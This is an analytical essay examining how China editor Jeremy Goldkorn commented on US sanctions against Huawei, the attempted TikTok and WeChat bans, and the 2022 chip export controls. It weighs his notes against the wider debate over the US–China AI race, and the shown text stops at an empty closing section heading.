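# Jeremy Goldkorn on US–China technology competition and export controls

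## Who Goldkorn is and the position from which he wrote

Jeremy Goldkorn is a South African-American editor and writer on China. From 2016 until it closed in November 2023, he was editor-in-chief of The China Project, a New York-based English-language news company on China that was called SupChina until September 2022. In those years the US government sanctioned the Chinese telecommunications manufacturer Huawei, tried to ban TikTok (the video app of the Chinese company ByteDance), and in October 2022 cut China off from the most advanced computing chips. Goldkorn commented on such events as they happened, usually in a few sentences at the top of a newsletter and sometimes at greater length on Sinica, a podcast he founded with the writer Kaiser Kuo.

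### The terms of the American debate

Export controls require a government licence to sell listed goods, software or know-how abroad. According to The Wire China's *Walling off China from America's best computer chip technology* (2025), Washington gradually tightened its limits on chip sales to China and pressed the Netherlands and Japan to do the same. The Internet Governance Project's *Running a race looking backwards* (2026), a critical piece, presents the military case for these controls in what is meant to be its strongest form. The argument is that AI would give China a decisive advantage in a direct conflict, and that chip controls can prevent this. The rival view is that the United States keeps its lead by selling its advanced chips everywhere and dominating the world market.

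The Entity List is the US Commerce Department's list of foreign organisations to which nobody may sell controlled US items without a licence. It restricts a company's suppliers, so a listed firm can still sell its products but may no longer be able to buy the parts it needs to make them.

Decoupling means the partial or full separation of the American and Chinese economies, and in this report mainly of their technology industries. A government can cause it deliberately, and companies can cause it unintentionally by switching to suppliers and customers that future rules won't affect.

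The hawkish turn is the shift from engagement with China to confrontation that began in both parties in Washington around 2017. In *That will teach me to be sunny*, a November 2025 issue of his newsletter The China Week, Goldkorn put the low point of American views of China at 2016 to 2023, the same years as his editorship. He added that this period roughly matched the height of "wolf warrior diplomacy", the combative style that Chinese diplomats adopted in those years, so he did not treat the souring as Washington's doing alone.

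### From Danwei to SupChina

Goldkorn, a native of Johannesburg, came to this argument as an outsider to both countries. He moved to China in 1995 and, according to his biography at ChinaFile, an online magazine of the Asia Society, became managing editor of Beijing's first independent English-language entertainment magazine. In 2003 he founded Danwei, a website that translated Chinese media and reported on China's press and internet industries. The Chinese authorities blocked it in 2009. He turned the business towards research services, and the Financial Times bought it in 2013.

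Sinica began in March 2010, when Goldkorn and Kuo were both living in Beijing and realised that there were no podcasts about China, as Kuo told Nico Luchsinger in *It Is Not Always Just About High-Level Politics*. At first they discussed the week's news with an occasional guest; later they brought in more economists, academics and authors. Goldkorn moved to Nashville, Tennessee, in 2015 and became editor of SupChina the next year. SupChina published Sinica from May 2016 until the company closed, according to Kuo in *And I'm back! Miss me?*, and Kuo has continued the show since without Goldkorn as a regular host.

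Goldkorn had first-hand knowledge of Chinese media, Chinese censorship and running small businesses in Beijing, but not of semiconductors. In the Sinica Podcast's *Transcript* of an episode from early 2025, just after the Chinese company DeepSeek had startled Americans with its R1 model, Kuo told listeners that neither he nor Goldkorn was equipped to go into the finer technical details. Goldkorn's experience is still relevant to chip controls, since much of that dispute concerns how the two governments will behave, and he had watched one of them closely for twenty years. But he would have no special authority in forecasting, for example, how fast Chinese engineers can replace an American component.

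### The editor's notes as evidence

Goldkorn opened Access, SupChina's newsletter for paying members, with a signed note under the words "My thoughts today". A weekly newsletter also had a note. Most of these notes take under a minute to read. *Editor's note for Wednesday, September 14, 2022* is typical. Xi Jinping had left China for the first time in 970 days, and Goldkorn asked whether Xi was showing confidence before the Communist Party congress in October, whether the "paranoid COVID-zero policy" was about to change, or whether Xi needed time with Vladimir Putin "to renew their strongman bromance".

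This shows that Goldkorn thought the COVID policy paranoid and had little reverence for Xi, but not what he wanted any government to do. This is a general difficulty with the notes, because an adjective is decent evidence of an attitude but poor evidence of a policy position.

Some of Goldkorn's pieces contain almost no opinion. In *The end of youthful optimism* (2022), sent out three weeks after the new chip rules, he listed the stories his newsroom had highlighted that week. One covered American charges against more than a dozen Chinese nationals in three espionage cases, including two people who had allegedly offered bribes for inside information on the case against Huawei. According to the headline, the crackdown had ensnared Huawei "yet again". The wording of a news headline doesn't establish what Goldkorn thought of Washington or Huawei, though "yet again" could suggest weariness with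 either.

Goldkorn's summaries of other people's arguments can be mistaken for his own views. His *Editor's note for Thursday, September 10, 2020* linked to an opinion piece by James Green defending diplomacy with China. Green had worked on US–China relations for the US government and in the private sector. Goldkorn explained that Green was not asking the United States to be soft, but arguing that it is "self-defeating to stop talking". Goldkorn may well have agreed, but what he wrote is a fair summary of Green's argument.

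Goldkorn could make a full argument in an editor's note. His *Editor's note for Monday, December 5, 2022* defends his decision to publish an anonymous opinion piece by student journalists at Yale, who had wanted to cover protests against China's COVID curbs for their student newspaper but would not use their real names. He reasoned that critical coverage of an authoritarian government can bring trouble on reporters and the people they quote or photograph. American journalism schools teach rules from places where that danger hardly exists, so editors must sometimes grant anonymity. He added that it is unfair to leave the whole risk with the writer, because editors are responsible for establishing that a story is accurate and fair. He then vouched in his own name that the students were who they said they were. The format left room for such arguments, so where a note on an American sanction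 runs to a single sentence, the brevity was at least partly his choice.

### Truth and sympathy

Goldkorn explained how he thought people should talk about China in The China Project's *The world according to Jeremy Goldkorn*, a live Sinica interview. He and Kuo recorded it in New York on 17 July 2019, and SupChina released it that August. He said that in the China field "everybody tiptoes around the issue so much of the time." Some do so because they fear offending the Chinese or the Communist Party. Others over-generalise, which he considered another way of not telling the truth. He wanted to say what was going on in China while being sympathetic to the country, which, he said, for some reason "pisses a lot of people off".

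He gave two reasons for wanting it. He said Americans were "in danger of demonizing all Chinese people, demonizing the country", which was a warning to hawks. But he also agreed with hawks that some people went easy on Beijing, complaining of an older generation of China watchers who were "always tweaking the reality to not offend people".

Both reflected his older complaint that outsiders know too little about China. China "has never been well covered, ever, by European or American media", he said in the same interview, contrasting what an English-speaking reader can find out about any block of Manhattan with the vast parts of China on which there is nothing in English. In China Digital Times' *China Beat interviews Jeremy Goldkorn of Danwei fame*, from his Danwei days, he called the mainstream media of the United States and other countries parochial and said they generally ignored China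 unless there was bad news or a spectacle such as the Olympics. His South African background also played a part. He told Kuo in 2019 that he used to be annoyed by Americans taking their own country as the baseline for what is normal. He thought the Chinese were very similar, since each people sees only its own country and "the other big one".

None of this is a position on export controls. Someone could agree with all of the New York interview and still think Chinese laboratories should not have the best American chips, because the interview is about how to speak of a country and its people, not what to sell them. One can fairly expect a person with these views to be impatient with sweeping suspicion of Chinese people or companies, and about equally impatient with anyone who denies that the Chinese state gives grounds for some of that suspicion.

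Three years later he was placing himself between two named camps. Victoria University of Wellington's *America's nutjob China hawks, useful idiots and the disappearing ground between them* is the notice for a lecture he was to give on 7 July 2022. It describes an American debate more polarised than ever, and a business community in which some want to make money from their Chinese connections while others "see lucre in decoupling". The notice refers to Goldkorn in the third person and may not be his own prose, so it is weaker evidence than a signed note. Still, the remark about lucre suggests that particular firms stand to gain from decoupling, and later critics of the controls have made the same point and named firms. The Internet Governance Project blames special-interest lobbying for the restrictive mood in Congress and cites the American memory-chip maker Micron, which has pushed for a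 bill called the MATCH Act.

Goldkorn, too, may have had an interest in continued ties between the two countries. His company sold news about China, mostly to people with some reason to follow the country, and a complete break between the two economies would presumably have left fewer of them. He was fairly open about where the money came from. His *Editor's Note for Thursday, March 3, 2022* told Access members that they and some other investors funded the company, and that anyone who invested could see pretty much all the books. He was answering Chinese nationalists who had spread the story that George Soros and various separatists paid for the site. He called them "nationalist entrepreneurs" who had found a way to make money from online rage, and likened them to some of the hosts on Fox. By the autumn, people in the United States were accusing the company of being secret agents of the Communist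 Party, which his *Editor's note for Monday, October 31, 2022* dismissed as nonsense. These attacks from both sides suggest that he had no audience he could safely flatter, though they don't prove that the publication was fair.

### A critic of Beijing

The charge that he was soft on the Party is hard to reconcile with what he wrote long before SupChina existed. Danwei was blocked in China on 3 July 2009, two days before deadly riots broke out in Ürümqi, the capital of Xinjiang, and the government shut out one foreign social network after another. "This year has been tighter than for many years," Goldkorn told the Wall Street Journal, as quoted in China Herald's *Internet nanny tighter than ever* (2009). That October he wrote about the blocking of his site in a Guardian column. When Google threatened a few months later to leave China unless it could operate without censorship, he described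 "the biggest sustained clampdown on the Internet that we've seen for years", as quoted in China Herald (2010). He also criticized Google's Chinese rival Baidu, which he said faced the same censorship "without the corporate culture that resents censorship".

He kept this up as an editor in America. After Chinese regulators removed Caixin, a respected business publication, from the list of sources that other Chinese sites may republish, Goldkorn wrote in his *Editor's note for Thursday, October 21, 2021* that this was another step to shut the country off "from criticism of any kind". He called it another brick in a wall that was "getting rather high now". He also disclosed in the note that his company produced a podcast with Caixin. A year earlier, in his *Editor's note for Tuesday, September 8, 2020*, he had written that "leading apologists for the Party's worst excesses" were helping to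 revive a defunct leftist magazine.

Goldkorn was blunter still about Xi. His *Editor's Note for Wednesday, July 13, 2022* calls Xi "a man of epochal ambition" and dismisses the question of whether he would seek a third or fourth term. The interesting questions, Goldkorn wrote, were how long Xi would live and what he would do with the time. He added that he had first predicted in a 2014 Sinica episode that Xi would try to stay on for life. That is his own recollection eight years later, but events since 2014 have fit the prediction. China abolished the presidential term limit in 2018, and Xi took his third term as Party leader in October 2022. Goldkorn had written in *Gloom and doom* (September 2022) that the Party congress would let Xi affirm his place "in the pantheon of Communist gods".

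### How he differed from Kuo

Goldkorn expressed many of his views in conversation with Kuo, but the two saw China differently. They discussed the difference in February 2024 on *Sinica comes roaring back in the Year of the Dragon*, the first Sinica Podcast episode after The China Project closed, and Goldkorn later wrote about it. In The China Week in November 2025, he described his "typical schtick" on the show as that of the cynic who cannot help pointing out all of China's failures, "the foil to Kaiser's enthusiasm and optimism about the country". By calling it a "schtick", he conceded that some of this was performance. Even so, Kuo's hopeful remarks about Beijing, or about what would follow if Washington relaxed, cannot be taken as Goldkorn's opinion, because the two differed in how hopeful they were.

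A lapse into optimism prompted that confession. On 5 November 2025 the two had recorded an episode about Americans' warming attitudes to China, which the Sinica Podcast's *We Were Right* describes as a fever breaking after years of panic, and for once Goldkorn had shared Kuo's good cheer. He credited the change mostly to "the clown show in Washington", which made Beijing look responsible by comparison, and to the Trump administration's purge of China hawks "in favor of unprincipled grifters". He also admitted hoping that less American hostility might nudge China towards openness, a hope that bears directly on the case against confrontation. The next day a festival of independent Chinese film in New York announced that it was cancelled because Chinese authorities were harassing filmmakers and participants who lived in China, and their families.

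## The Huawei sanctions and the first attempt to ban TikTok, 2018 to 2020

On 1 December 2018, Canadian authorities in Vancouver arrested Meng Wanzhou, Huawei's chief financial officer and the daughter of its founder, Ren Zhengfei. The United States wanted her over allegations that Huawei had violated American sanctions on Iran, according to DigiChina's *What the Huawei Executive's Arrest Could Mean for the U.S.-China Relations* (2018). A SupChina newsletter that month, *Meng Wanzhou is accused of fraud and violating Iran sanctions*, called the arrest "shocking". The newsletter opened with an announcement from "Jeremy Goldkorn and team", so Goldkorn may or may not have written that word, and it does not imply that the arrest was unlawful.

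The outlet's unsigned first report, *One Huawei scion arrested in Canada, another waltzes in Paris*, collected other people's reactions. The commentator Patrick Chovanec thought Meng should stand trial if she had broken the law, but that it was "disgusting" for the White House to talk of her as a bargaining chip in trade talks. Soon afterwards, Goldkorn discussed the case on Sinica, in *Huawei and the tech cold war*, with Samm Sacks and Paul Triolo, two specialists in Chinese technology policy. The published notes to the episode record the guests' arguments and, from Goldkorn, a book recommendation.

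Their conversation touched on the main security argument against Huawei, which concerns what the company could do in future. The firm that builds a phone network usually maintains it and updates its software, so it keeps its access. Chinese law obliges companies to assist the state's intelligence work. A country with a Huawei network would therefore rely on Beijing never to use that access for spying or, in a crisis, for sabotage. Australia had barred Huawei from its 5G networks in August 2018, and New Zealand had just stopped a large operator from using Huawei's equipment. One of the Sinica guests replied that Huawei worked in 170 countries and would lose that business if it were plainly doing Beijing's bidding, and that the company was now being "forced to prove a negative". The risk of losing business is a good reason to think Huawei would rather not spy, but a weaker reason to think it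 would refuse if ordered to.

### The Entity List

Washington then went well beyond keeping Huawei out of networks. On 16 May 2019 the Commerce Department put Huawei and 68 of its foreign affiliates on the Entity List, which meant that suppliers needed licences to sell to them. Freshfields explains in *US Bans Exports to Huawei and Announces Broader Transaction Review Program* (2019) that the department would normally refuse these licences, and that the requirement also covered foreign products with more than a minimal share of American content.

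The day before, Donald Trump had signed an executive order that let the department stop Americans from buying communications technology from firms controlled by a "foreign adversary". Like earlier restrictions, the order dealt with Huawei's sales in America. According to Lawfare, a website on national security law, the government had kept Huawei from bidding for federal contracts in 2014 and barred agencies and contractors from using its products in 2018. Bill Bishop, who writes the China newsletter Sinocism, saw at once that the listing was much more serious than the order. He thought it looked close to the "ZTE death sentence", the 2018 export ban that had nearly put another Chinese telecoms manufacturer out of business.

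Goldkorn signed the item on Huawei in The China Project's *Trump threatens nuclear option for Huawei; China formally arrests Canadian hostages* (2019). He wrote that Huawei stood to lose American components vital to its supply chain, that Qualcomm, Intel and Broadcom would lose business, and that mobile operators around the world could feel the effects. He mistakenly attributed the threat to Huawei's component supply to the executive order, when it came from the listing. He gave no opinion on whether Washington was right. He included points against the Chinese side, describing China's detention of two Canadians, Michael Kovrig and Michael Spavor, as "apparent retaliation" for Meng's arrest and passing on a Dutch report that intelligence services were investigating Huawei over espionage.

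### How the product rule reached Taiwan

The listing left a large gap. Huawei designed its own Kirin phone processors but had no factory that could make them, so it relied on the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC. A processor made in Taiwan has little American content, so TSMC could keep supplying Huawei. CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, wrote in 2020 that direct American exports to Huawei were already limited, but that the company could still send its designs to foreign foundries that used American equipment.

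On 15 May 2020 the Commerce Department closed that route with the foreign direct product rule, which applied to chips based on how they were made, whereas the older test was based on what they contained. A foundry abroad that used certain American equipment to make a chip from one of Huawei's designs needed an American licence to ship it to Huawei. This affected practically every advanced foundry. According to the market analysts Counterpoint Research, the three largest American makers of chipmaking machines had more than 40 percent of the world market in 2019. The rest of the market was little help, because a production line needs many kinds of machine and a foundry can't simply leave out the American ones. The three leading suppliers of chip-design software were also American, which put Huawei's own design work at risk.

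Foundries had until 14 September to deliver chips already in production, according to Orrick's *Commerce Department Expands Export Controls Regarding Huawei* (2020). Northam (2020) reported for American public radio that TSMC had announced a plant in Arizona one day before the rule appeared.

Huawei could still buy finished chips that other companies had designed. On 17 August the department ended this too, by extending the rule to any chip made with the specified American technology if Huawei was a party to the sale.

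Goldkorn wrote about the extension two days later, in his *Editor's note for Wednesday, August 19, 2020*. He reported an industry executive's view that the new restrictions would "kill" Huawei, and added that this assessment "seems to be shared by many". He also cited the Financial Times, which had called the move a "mortal threat". He admitted that he had been writing "apocalyptic headlines" rather regularly, and introduced the international relations scholar John Mearsheimer, who feared a nuclear war between the two countries, as "another pessimist". Goldkorn was gloomy and seems to have found the forecast about Huawei credible, but he didn't quite make it himself.

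After the September deadline passed, his *Editor's note for Wednesday, September 16, 2020* called the freeze on sales to Huawei the big story of the day. He spent most of the note on American indictments of five Chinese hackers accused of breaking into the systems of more than 100 companies and other victims, including pro-democracy activists in Hong Kong. He didn't connect the hackers with Huawei, though one could read the note as a reminder that Washington had real grievances. Neither note argues for or against the sanctions.

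Fear of espionage through phone networks is a reason to keep Huawei out of those networks, but it isn't obviously a reason to stop a company in Taiwan from making processors for phones sold in Shenzhen. Defending the foreign direct product rule requires some further aim, such as weakening Huawei as a business or slowing Chinese technology generally. It is unclear from these notes whether Goldkorn accepted such an aim in 2020.

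### The orders against TikTok and WeChat

Goldkorn's *Editor's note for Friday, July 31, 2020* reported that the administration might order TikTok's Chinese owner to sell the app to an American company. "Every day brings another U.S. move against China", he wrote, and he added in the next paragraph that every day also brought another assault on Hong Kong's civil society. The city's government had just postponed its legislative election for a year, and he thought it did so to crush the opposition first. Trump had mused about delaying the American election, and Goldkorn suggested calling the coincidence "the grim convergence".

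He used the phrase again, more seriously, in his *Editor's note for Tuesday, August 4, 2020*. The two governments were then restricting each other's journalists in a dispute over visas, and the United States was planning to ban TikTok or force its sale. Considering both developments, he wrote that the two countries seemed headed for "a grim convergence of techno-nationalism and restrictions on media freedoms". This was his most substantial objection to the campaign against TikTok that summer. He was criticizing both countries by accusing the United States of coming to resemble China.

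Trump issued two nearly identical orders on 6 August, one against TikTok and one against WeChat, the Chinese messaging app owned by Tencent. WilmerHale's *New Executive Orders Target Chinese Apps* (2020) explains that the orders prohibited Americans from making transactions with the apps after 45 days, and that the Commerce Department was to define those transactions in the meantime. Goldkorn began the next newsletter, *Editor's note for Friday, August 7, 2020*, with "No commentary today", then mocked Xi Jinping's third volume of speeches and essays, sure that nobody in the world wanted to read it.

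On 18 September the administration announced that TikTok and WeChat would disappear from American app stores that Sunday. Seiff noted in *Technical Difficulties*, a ChinaFile discussion, that the day passed without any effect. A federal judge in California had stayed the WeChat ban, as Lashinsky and Pressman (2020) reported in *The Trump administration's TikTok policy is incoherent*. The judge found that WeChat's users had raised serious questions about free speech, since many Chinese speakers had no real substitute for the app. In Washington, Judge Carl Nichols blocked the ban on TikTok downloads on 27 September. The emergency powers law Trump relied on does not let a president stop the exchange of "informational materials", a term that probably covers much of what people post on TikTok. Neither ban took effect, and Joe Biden revoked both orders in June 2021.

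The day after Nichols's ruling, Goldkorn's *Editor's note for Monday, September 28, 2020* referred to the administration's "rushed efforts to cleanse the American internet of Chinese-owned communications apps". He was criticizing the method with "rushed" and mocking Secretary of State Mike Pompeo with "cleanse", since Pompeo had been promoting a "clean" network free of Chinese companies. Goldkorn's *Editor's note for Thursday, August 6, 2020* had pointed out that Chinese-language media were translating Pompeo's catchphrase as *jìngwǎng xíngdòng*, or "clean internet campaign". Chinese authorities use the same name for their own sweeps of online content. Goldkorn didn't explain the joke, but most of his readers would have understood it.

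### Manipulation and reciprocity

None of this answers the best argument for acting against TikTok. The app's algorithm determines what each user sees, and hardly anyone outside the company can tell why a given video appears or doesn't. If the Communist Party can pressure ByteDance, it might get the company to bury some subjects and promote others to a huge American audience. ChinaTalk's *What to Do About TikTok and WeChat* favoured a ban on the grounds that TikTok was unlikely ever to offer enough transparency to keep the platform from becoming a "playground for foreign interference". *TikTok and WeChat*, a report by the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, a think tank, examined how TikTok handled protests, LGBTQ+ subjects and Xinjiang. The US State Department, which was not a neutral party, paid for the report.

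Goldkorn came closest to defending ByteDance in his *Editor's note for Tuesday, August 18, 2020*, where he called TikTok "a rather American company". He based this on an article in The Wire China about ByteDance's American and Japanese investors, including the endowment funds of Ivy League universities. These investors would profit from TikTok, but the Chinese government could still put pressure on its engineers because the company has managers in Beijing.

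His complaint about method holds up better, partly because people who took the danger seriously shared it. In September, Trump favored a deal that would give the American companies Oracle and Walmart a stake in TikTok. In Sinocism's *Taiwan; Party embrace of private enterprises; Liu He and indigenous innovation*, Bishop called the process "increasingly grotesque and damaging". He agreed with the technology analyst Ben Thompson that the reported terms would do almost nothing about the algorithm, and so would leave the Party as able to censor and push propaganda as before.

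Tim Wu, a law professor at Columbia University, made a different argument in the New York Times that August. For years, China had blocked Facebook, Google, Twitter and other foreign platforms while its own companies had open access to markets abroad. Wu thought that a country that refused to follow the rules of the open internet was not entitled to its benefits, and that a ban on TikTok was overdue. The losses to American firms were probably large. According to written testimony to the Senate Finance Committee in June 2020, Google had forgone an estimated $32.5 billion in search revenue between 2013 and 2019 after leaving China.

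Rebecca MacKinnon, who had written a book on internet freedom, gave the usual reply in The China Project's *After TikTok, what happens to internet freedom?* (2020). She said that blocking Chinese products because China blocks American ones amounts to saying, "In order to spite China, let's turn ourselves into China." Goldkorn had expressed much the same worry when he wrote of a "grim convergence" before Wu's article appeared. He could hardly have disputed Wu's facts, having lost his own website to Chinese censors in 2009. The disagreement is about what follows from those facts. MacKinnon's reply seems right if a ban is meant as punishment, but it doesn't address a ban meant to pressure Beijing into opening its market. Whether that could work depends on whether Beijing would ever trade away its censorship for ByteDance's profits, and Goldkorn's opinion of the Party suggests that he would have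 doubted it.

### Decoupling as forecast and as fact

The note about TikTok's investors also contains Goldkorn's plainest sentence on decoupling in these years. Decoupling "is going to hurt a lot of people all over the world", he wrote, including many who had no idea that their pensions had anything to do with relations between the two countries. He makes this forecast with regret but doesn't call decoupling a mistake, and a hawk could expect the same harm and still support it. His example is also awkward, because according to the passage he quoted from The Wire China, the endowments would make "a fortune on any sale", so a forced sale might have suited them well. They would have lost money from a ban or a wider break between the two economies.

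By 2022 Goldkorn was writing about decoupling as something that had already happened. He introduced an article about large Chinese companies withdrawing their shares from American exchanges, written by Dexter Roberts, who had reported from China during the same two decades that Goldkorn lived there. The news filled him with nostalgia for "the go-go years of the 1990s and 2000s", he wrote in *Decoupling*, an editor's note of 19 August 2022, and he agreed with Roberts that the era was over. He blamed nobody in particular. In the summer of 2020 he had assigned responsibility to both countries, discussing American measures alongside Chinese ones and writing about where both countries were heading, but he plainly blamed the Trump administration for the attack on the apps.

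### Huawei after the sanctions

Huawei survived the restrictions, but for a time they nearly destroyed its phone business. It was briefly the world's largest phone maker in mid-2020. That November it sold its cheaper brand, Honor, and in 2021 its total revenue fell by more than a quarter. Then in August 2023 it released the Mate 60 Pro, a phone with a new Kirin processor made in China by SMIC, the country's largest chip manufacturer. Thompson argued in his newsletter, Stratechery, that this 7-nanometre chip shouldn't have surprised anyone and that Washington shouldn't overreact to it. *Huawei's 'Spare Tyre 2.0' and the Limits of US Sanctions*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, described Huawei's new 5G chip as an innovation that the sanctions had delayed by years. Both can be right, since a long delay helps a rival even if it is temporary.

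In 2026 Huawei is again a major phone maker in China. It also has a growing AI chip business, from which it expects $12 billion in revenue this year, according to the newsletter AI Central. The executive Goldkorn quoted in 2020 was wrong, but Goldkorn's wording leaves open whether he believed him.

He has since taken the opposite view. In *Huawei isn't going away*, a June 2025 issue of The China Week, he annotated Ren's interview with the People's Daily, the Party's newspaper. Ren conceded that Huawei's individual chips were a generation behind American ones, but said the company made up for this with mathematics and by linking many chips together. Goldkorn took the "real message" to be that Washington could restrict hardware sales but Chinese companies would find ways to compensate for backward chips. He was interpreting what Ren wanted people to hear, though the issue's title suggests that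 he believed it too. He was writing nearly two years after the Mate 60 Pro came out, when reaching that conclusion no longer took much foresight.

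## The October 2022 chip controls and the AI race

On 7 October 2022 the Biden administration issued export controls that applied to all of China, whereas the Huawei sanctions had applied to one company and its affiliates. The administration wanted to keep China from buying the chips used to train advanced AI systems and from learning to make them.

### What the rules restricted

Greg Allen of the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, called the rules "a genuine landmark in U.S.-China relations" in *Choking off China's Access to the Future of AI*. The rules covered finished AI chips, the American software for designing them, the machines for manufacturing them, and the components China might use to build those machines itself. If Washington had banned only the chips, Chinese firms could have bought American tools and made substitutes.

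A chip needed a licence if it exceeded both of two thresholds, one for how fast it computes and one for how fast it exchanges data with other chips. The second threshold mattered because developers train large models on thousands of chips that must constantly pass results to each other. Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips, soon got around the test by slowing the connections on its best products while leaving their computing speed largely alone. It sold the altered chips to China legally for about a year. The Commerce Department dropped the connection test in October 2023.

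The manufacturing rules applied to Chinese factories capable of making advanced processors or memory chips. CSIS explained in *Assessing the New Semiconductor Export Controls* that exporters needed a licence to send these factories machines or even spare parts, and that some "U.S. persons" needed one to help develop or produce chips in China. The term includes American citizens and green card holders wherever they live. Several Chinese chip companies employed such people as executives and senior engineers, who now had to get a licence, stop the work or give up their citizenship or green card.

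Officials have to put a company on the Entity List by name, and the company may still get what it wants through a reseller or a new subsidiary. The October 2022 controls instead depended on a chip's performance and destination, so a Chinese university modelling the weather needed the same licence as a weapons laboratory. Washington also reused the foreign direct product rule, which it had strengthened to use against Huawei, to stop TSMC from making the restricted chips for Chinese customers.

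The Commerce Department justified the controls on military and human rights grounds, saying that China used advanced chips and supercomputers to develop weapons, speed up military planning and monitor its own citizens. Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, had given a broader reason in a speech on 16 September. He said the United States had once been content to stay a couple of generations ahead in chips, but now had to keep "as large of a lead as possible". One can accept the department's reason and reject Sullivan's. If the only worry is weapons, a reliable way of keeping chips out of military hands would be enough, whereas if the aim is to maximise the lead, even a harmless Chinese company's progress is a loss.

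### Goldkorn's notes in October 2022

Four days before the rules came out, Goldkorn wrote about Taiwan in his *Editor's note for Monday, October 3, 2022*. He said people had often asked him that year whether China would invade, and he answered with the opinion of John Culver, a veteran CIA analyst he called "a very well-informed source". Culver's view was that preparations for an invasion would be visible months in advance and that there were no signs of any for the next several years. In the same note, Goldkorn advertised his company's conference by asking what was next for the "ever-worsening" US–China relationship. *Editor's note for Tuesday, October 4, 2022* recommended reading on Chinese propaganda abroad and on how Beijing had alienated India.

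On 12 October, the day the restrictions on US persons took effect, he wrote about the pandemic in *COVID zero is here to stay*, which does not mention chips. It cites commentaries in the People's Daily and the news that a Shanghai district was hiring 575 pandemic workers on two-year contracts.

Goldkorn mentioned the chip controls two days later in his weekly note, *No, China isn't throwing the doors open again*. He began with the Party congress opening that Sunday, and wrote that the only certainty was that Xi would emerge "stronger than ever". He then listed seven of the week's stories. The chip rules came last, after stories about a protest banner on a Beijing bridge and China's activities in the Arctic. The headline for the chip story described the rules as Biden's "most aggressive" move on China so far, with those quotation marks in the original, and Goldkorn added no comment.

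His *Editor's Note for Tuesday, October 25, 2022* was again about the congress, but the newsroom was following the chip rules closely. That day's unsigned list of links, The China Project's *Highlighted Links for Tuesday, October 25, 2022* (2022), put chips at the top of its business news, with articles on the trouble the rules were causing Samsung and SK Hynix, the two big South Korean memory-chip makers, and on Intel's chief executive, who considered the restrictions inevitable.

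Goldkorn therefore gave no opinion of the controls in these notes, though he may have given one on a podcast or at one of the company's webinars. The notes show that he considered Chinese politics most important that month, a reasonable choice for the editor of a China publication in the week of a congress that meets once every five years. He was right about Xi, who filled the top leadership with allies, but wrong about COVID zero. Beijing abandoned that policy less than two months after he wrote that it was, "it seems", here to stay, while the chip controls have lasted much longer.

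### Chips and AI in 2023

In the second half of 2023, Goldkorn published articles under his own name on the disappearance of the foreign minister Qin Gang, an apparent purge in the Chinese missile force, and Xi's visit to Xinjiang. One article dealt with AI, reporting that Beijing's city authorities had drafted rules for online medical consultations that would bar AI from prescribing drugs without human supervision. He covered this as a story about Chinese regulation and did not mention rivalry with the United States.

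Goldkorn's colleagues wrote the chip stories. In *The latest U.S. chip export controls*, Eduardo Jaramillo interviewed Reva Goujon of the research firm Rhodium Group about the revised October 2023 controls. Jaramillo also covered Biden's limits on American investment in Chinese technology. Nadya Yeh reported Beijing's restrictions on exports of gallium and germanium, two metals used in chipmaking. Kyriakos Petrakakos argued that the U.S. controls might push lagging Chinese manufacturers to innovate and join the industry's leaders.

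Goldkorn had an obvious occasion to talk about AI competition in April 2023, when China's internet regulator published draft rules for generative AI. One expert in DigiChina's *How will China's Generative AI Regulations Shape the Future?* said the draft went further than earlier Chinese rules on the data that companies may use for training. On 11 April the American public radio programme The World covered the draft along with Alibaba's new chatbot. The summary of that broadcast, *China to rein in AI chat* (2023), presents the rules as a clampdown by a state afraid of losing control. It neither names nor quotes Goldkorn, so it can't be used as a statement of his view. Sinica also released an episode on the draft, *China's draft regulations on generative AI, with Kendra Schaefer and Jeremy Daum* (2023), hosted by Kuo. The Jeremy in its title is a legal scholar at Yale, not Goldkorn.

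### Whether he believed in an AI race

The AI race narrative was by then well established in Washington. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the technology industry, traced how the narrative grew from an occasional talking point into an institutional position promoted jointly by government, the military and technology companies. That history includes the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which Congress created. Its chairman, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, later founded the Special Competitive Studies Project. Sullivan gave his speech about keeping the largest possible lead at that organisation's summit.

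Companies also used the idea of an AI race for their own purposes. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* quotes the investor Marc Andreessen, who argued in an essay against AI safety regulation that the greatest risk of AI was Chinese dominance. His argument implies that American rules would slow America down and let China win. But China was drafting binding rules for chatbots at about the same time, so it is hard to argue that only America would accept the handicap of regulation. A believer in the race could reply, with some justification, that Beijing regulates speech but leaves its companies' computing ambitions alone.

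*The Real Stakes of the AI Race* makes a more basic objection, arguing that neither governments nor companies have a clear vision of what "winning" would look like or what they would get for their investments. A six-month lead might be worth little if AI progress is continuous and methods spread quickly, but it could be decisive if some level of AI would let its first owner pull permanently ahead. Most of the disagreement about the race is over which of these conditions is true.

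Goldkorn took no side on the AI race in his notes of October 2022 or in the comments on Huawei he published in 2025. His worry in August 2020 about a "grim convergence" suggests that he would dislike a contest in which each government copies the other's controls. But he expressed it two years before ChatGPT, and someone can dislike a race and still think it is happening. His remark in June 2025 that Chinese companies would find ways around hardware restrictions is about whether controls work, and someone who wanted tighter controls could say the same. These remarks are not enough to class him as either a believer in the AI race or a critic of it.

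### The case for the controls

That remark is still the closest he came to judging the chip controls, and there is now a good deal of evidence on it.

Supporters point out that computing power is the ingredient of AI that a government can most easily withhold. Anyone can copy a published method, but advanced chips are physical objects made by a handful of companies, nearly all of which depend on American technology. A country with fewer chips can train fewer large models and run fewer copies of them for business, analysing satellite images or directing drones. Martijn Rasser and Kevin Wolf, a former Commerce official, argued in *The Right Time For Chip Export Controls* (2022) that despite some flaws the administration had got the scope, scale and timing right. Acting early makes sense if China still needs foreign machines but would need them less every year. The controls work only if other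 countries join in, since otherwise Dutch and Japanese toolmakers would take over the American firms' customers. CSIS therefore stressed cooperation among allies, and the Netherlands and Japan announced their own restrictions in 2023.

The argument is stronger for AI across the economy than for the military. Training the largest models takes tens of thousands of chips, which are hard to smuggle unnoticed. Many military programs need far fewer, and a determined military can probably get a few thousand.

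DeepSeek's success is weaker evidence that the controls failed than is often claimed. The company trained the model underlying R1 on about 2,000 Nvidia H800s, chips with slowed connections that Nvidia could sell to China until October 2023. Its engineers worked around a badly drawn restriction that Washington had since tightened. Its founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that his problem was the ban on advanced chips and had never been money. Still, the best Chinese models are now only a few months behind the best publicly available American ones. The gap might have closed altogether without the controls, but anyone who expected them to keep China years behind was wrong. On this point, Goldkorn's view of Chinese companies' ability to compensate has held up well.

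### Self-sufficiency and Huawei's chips

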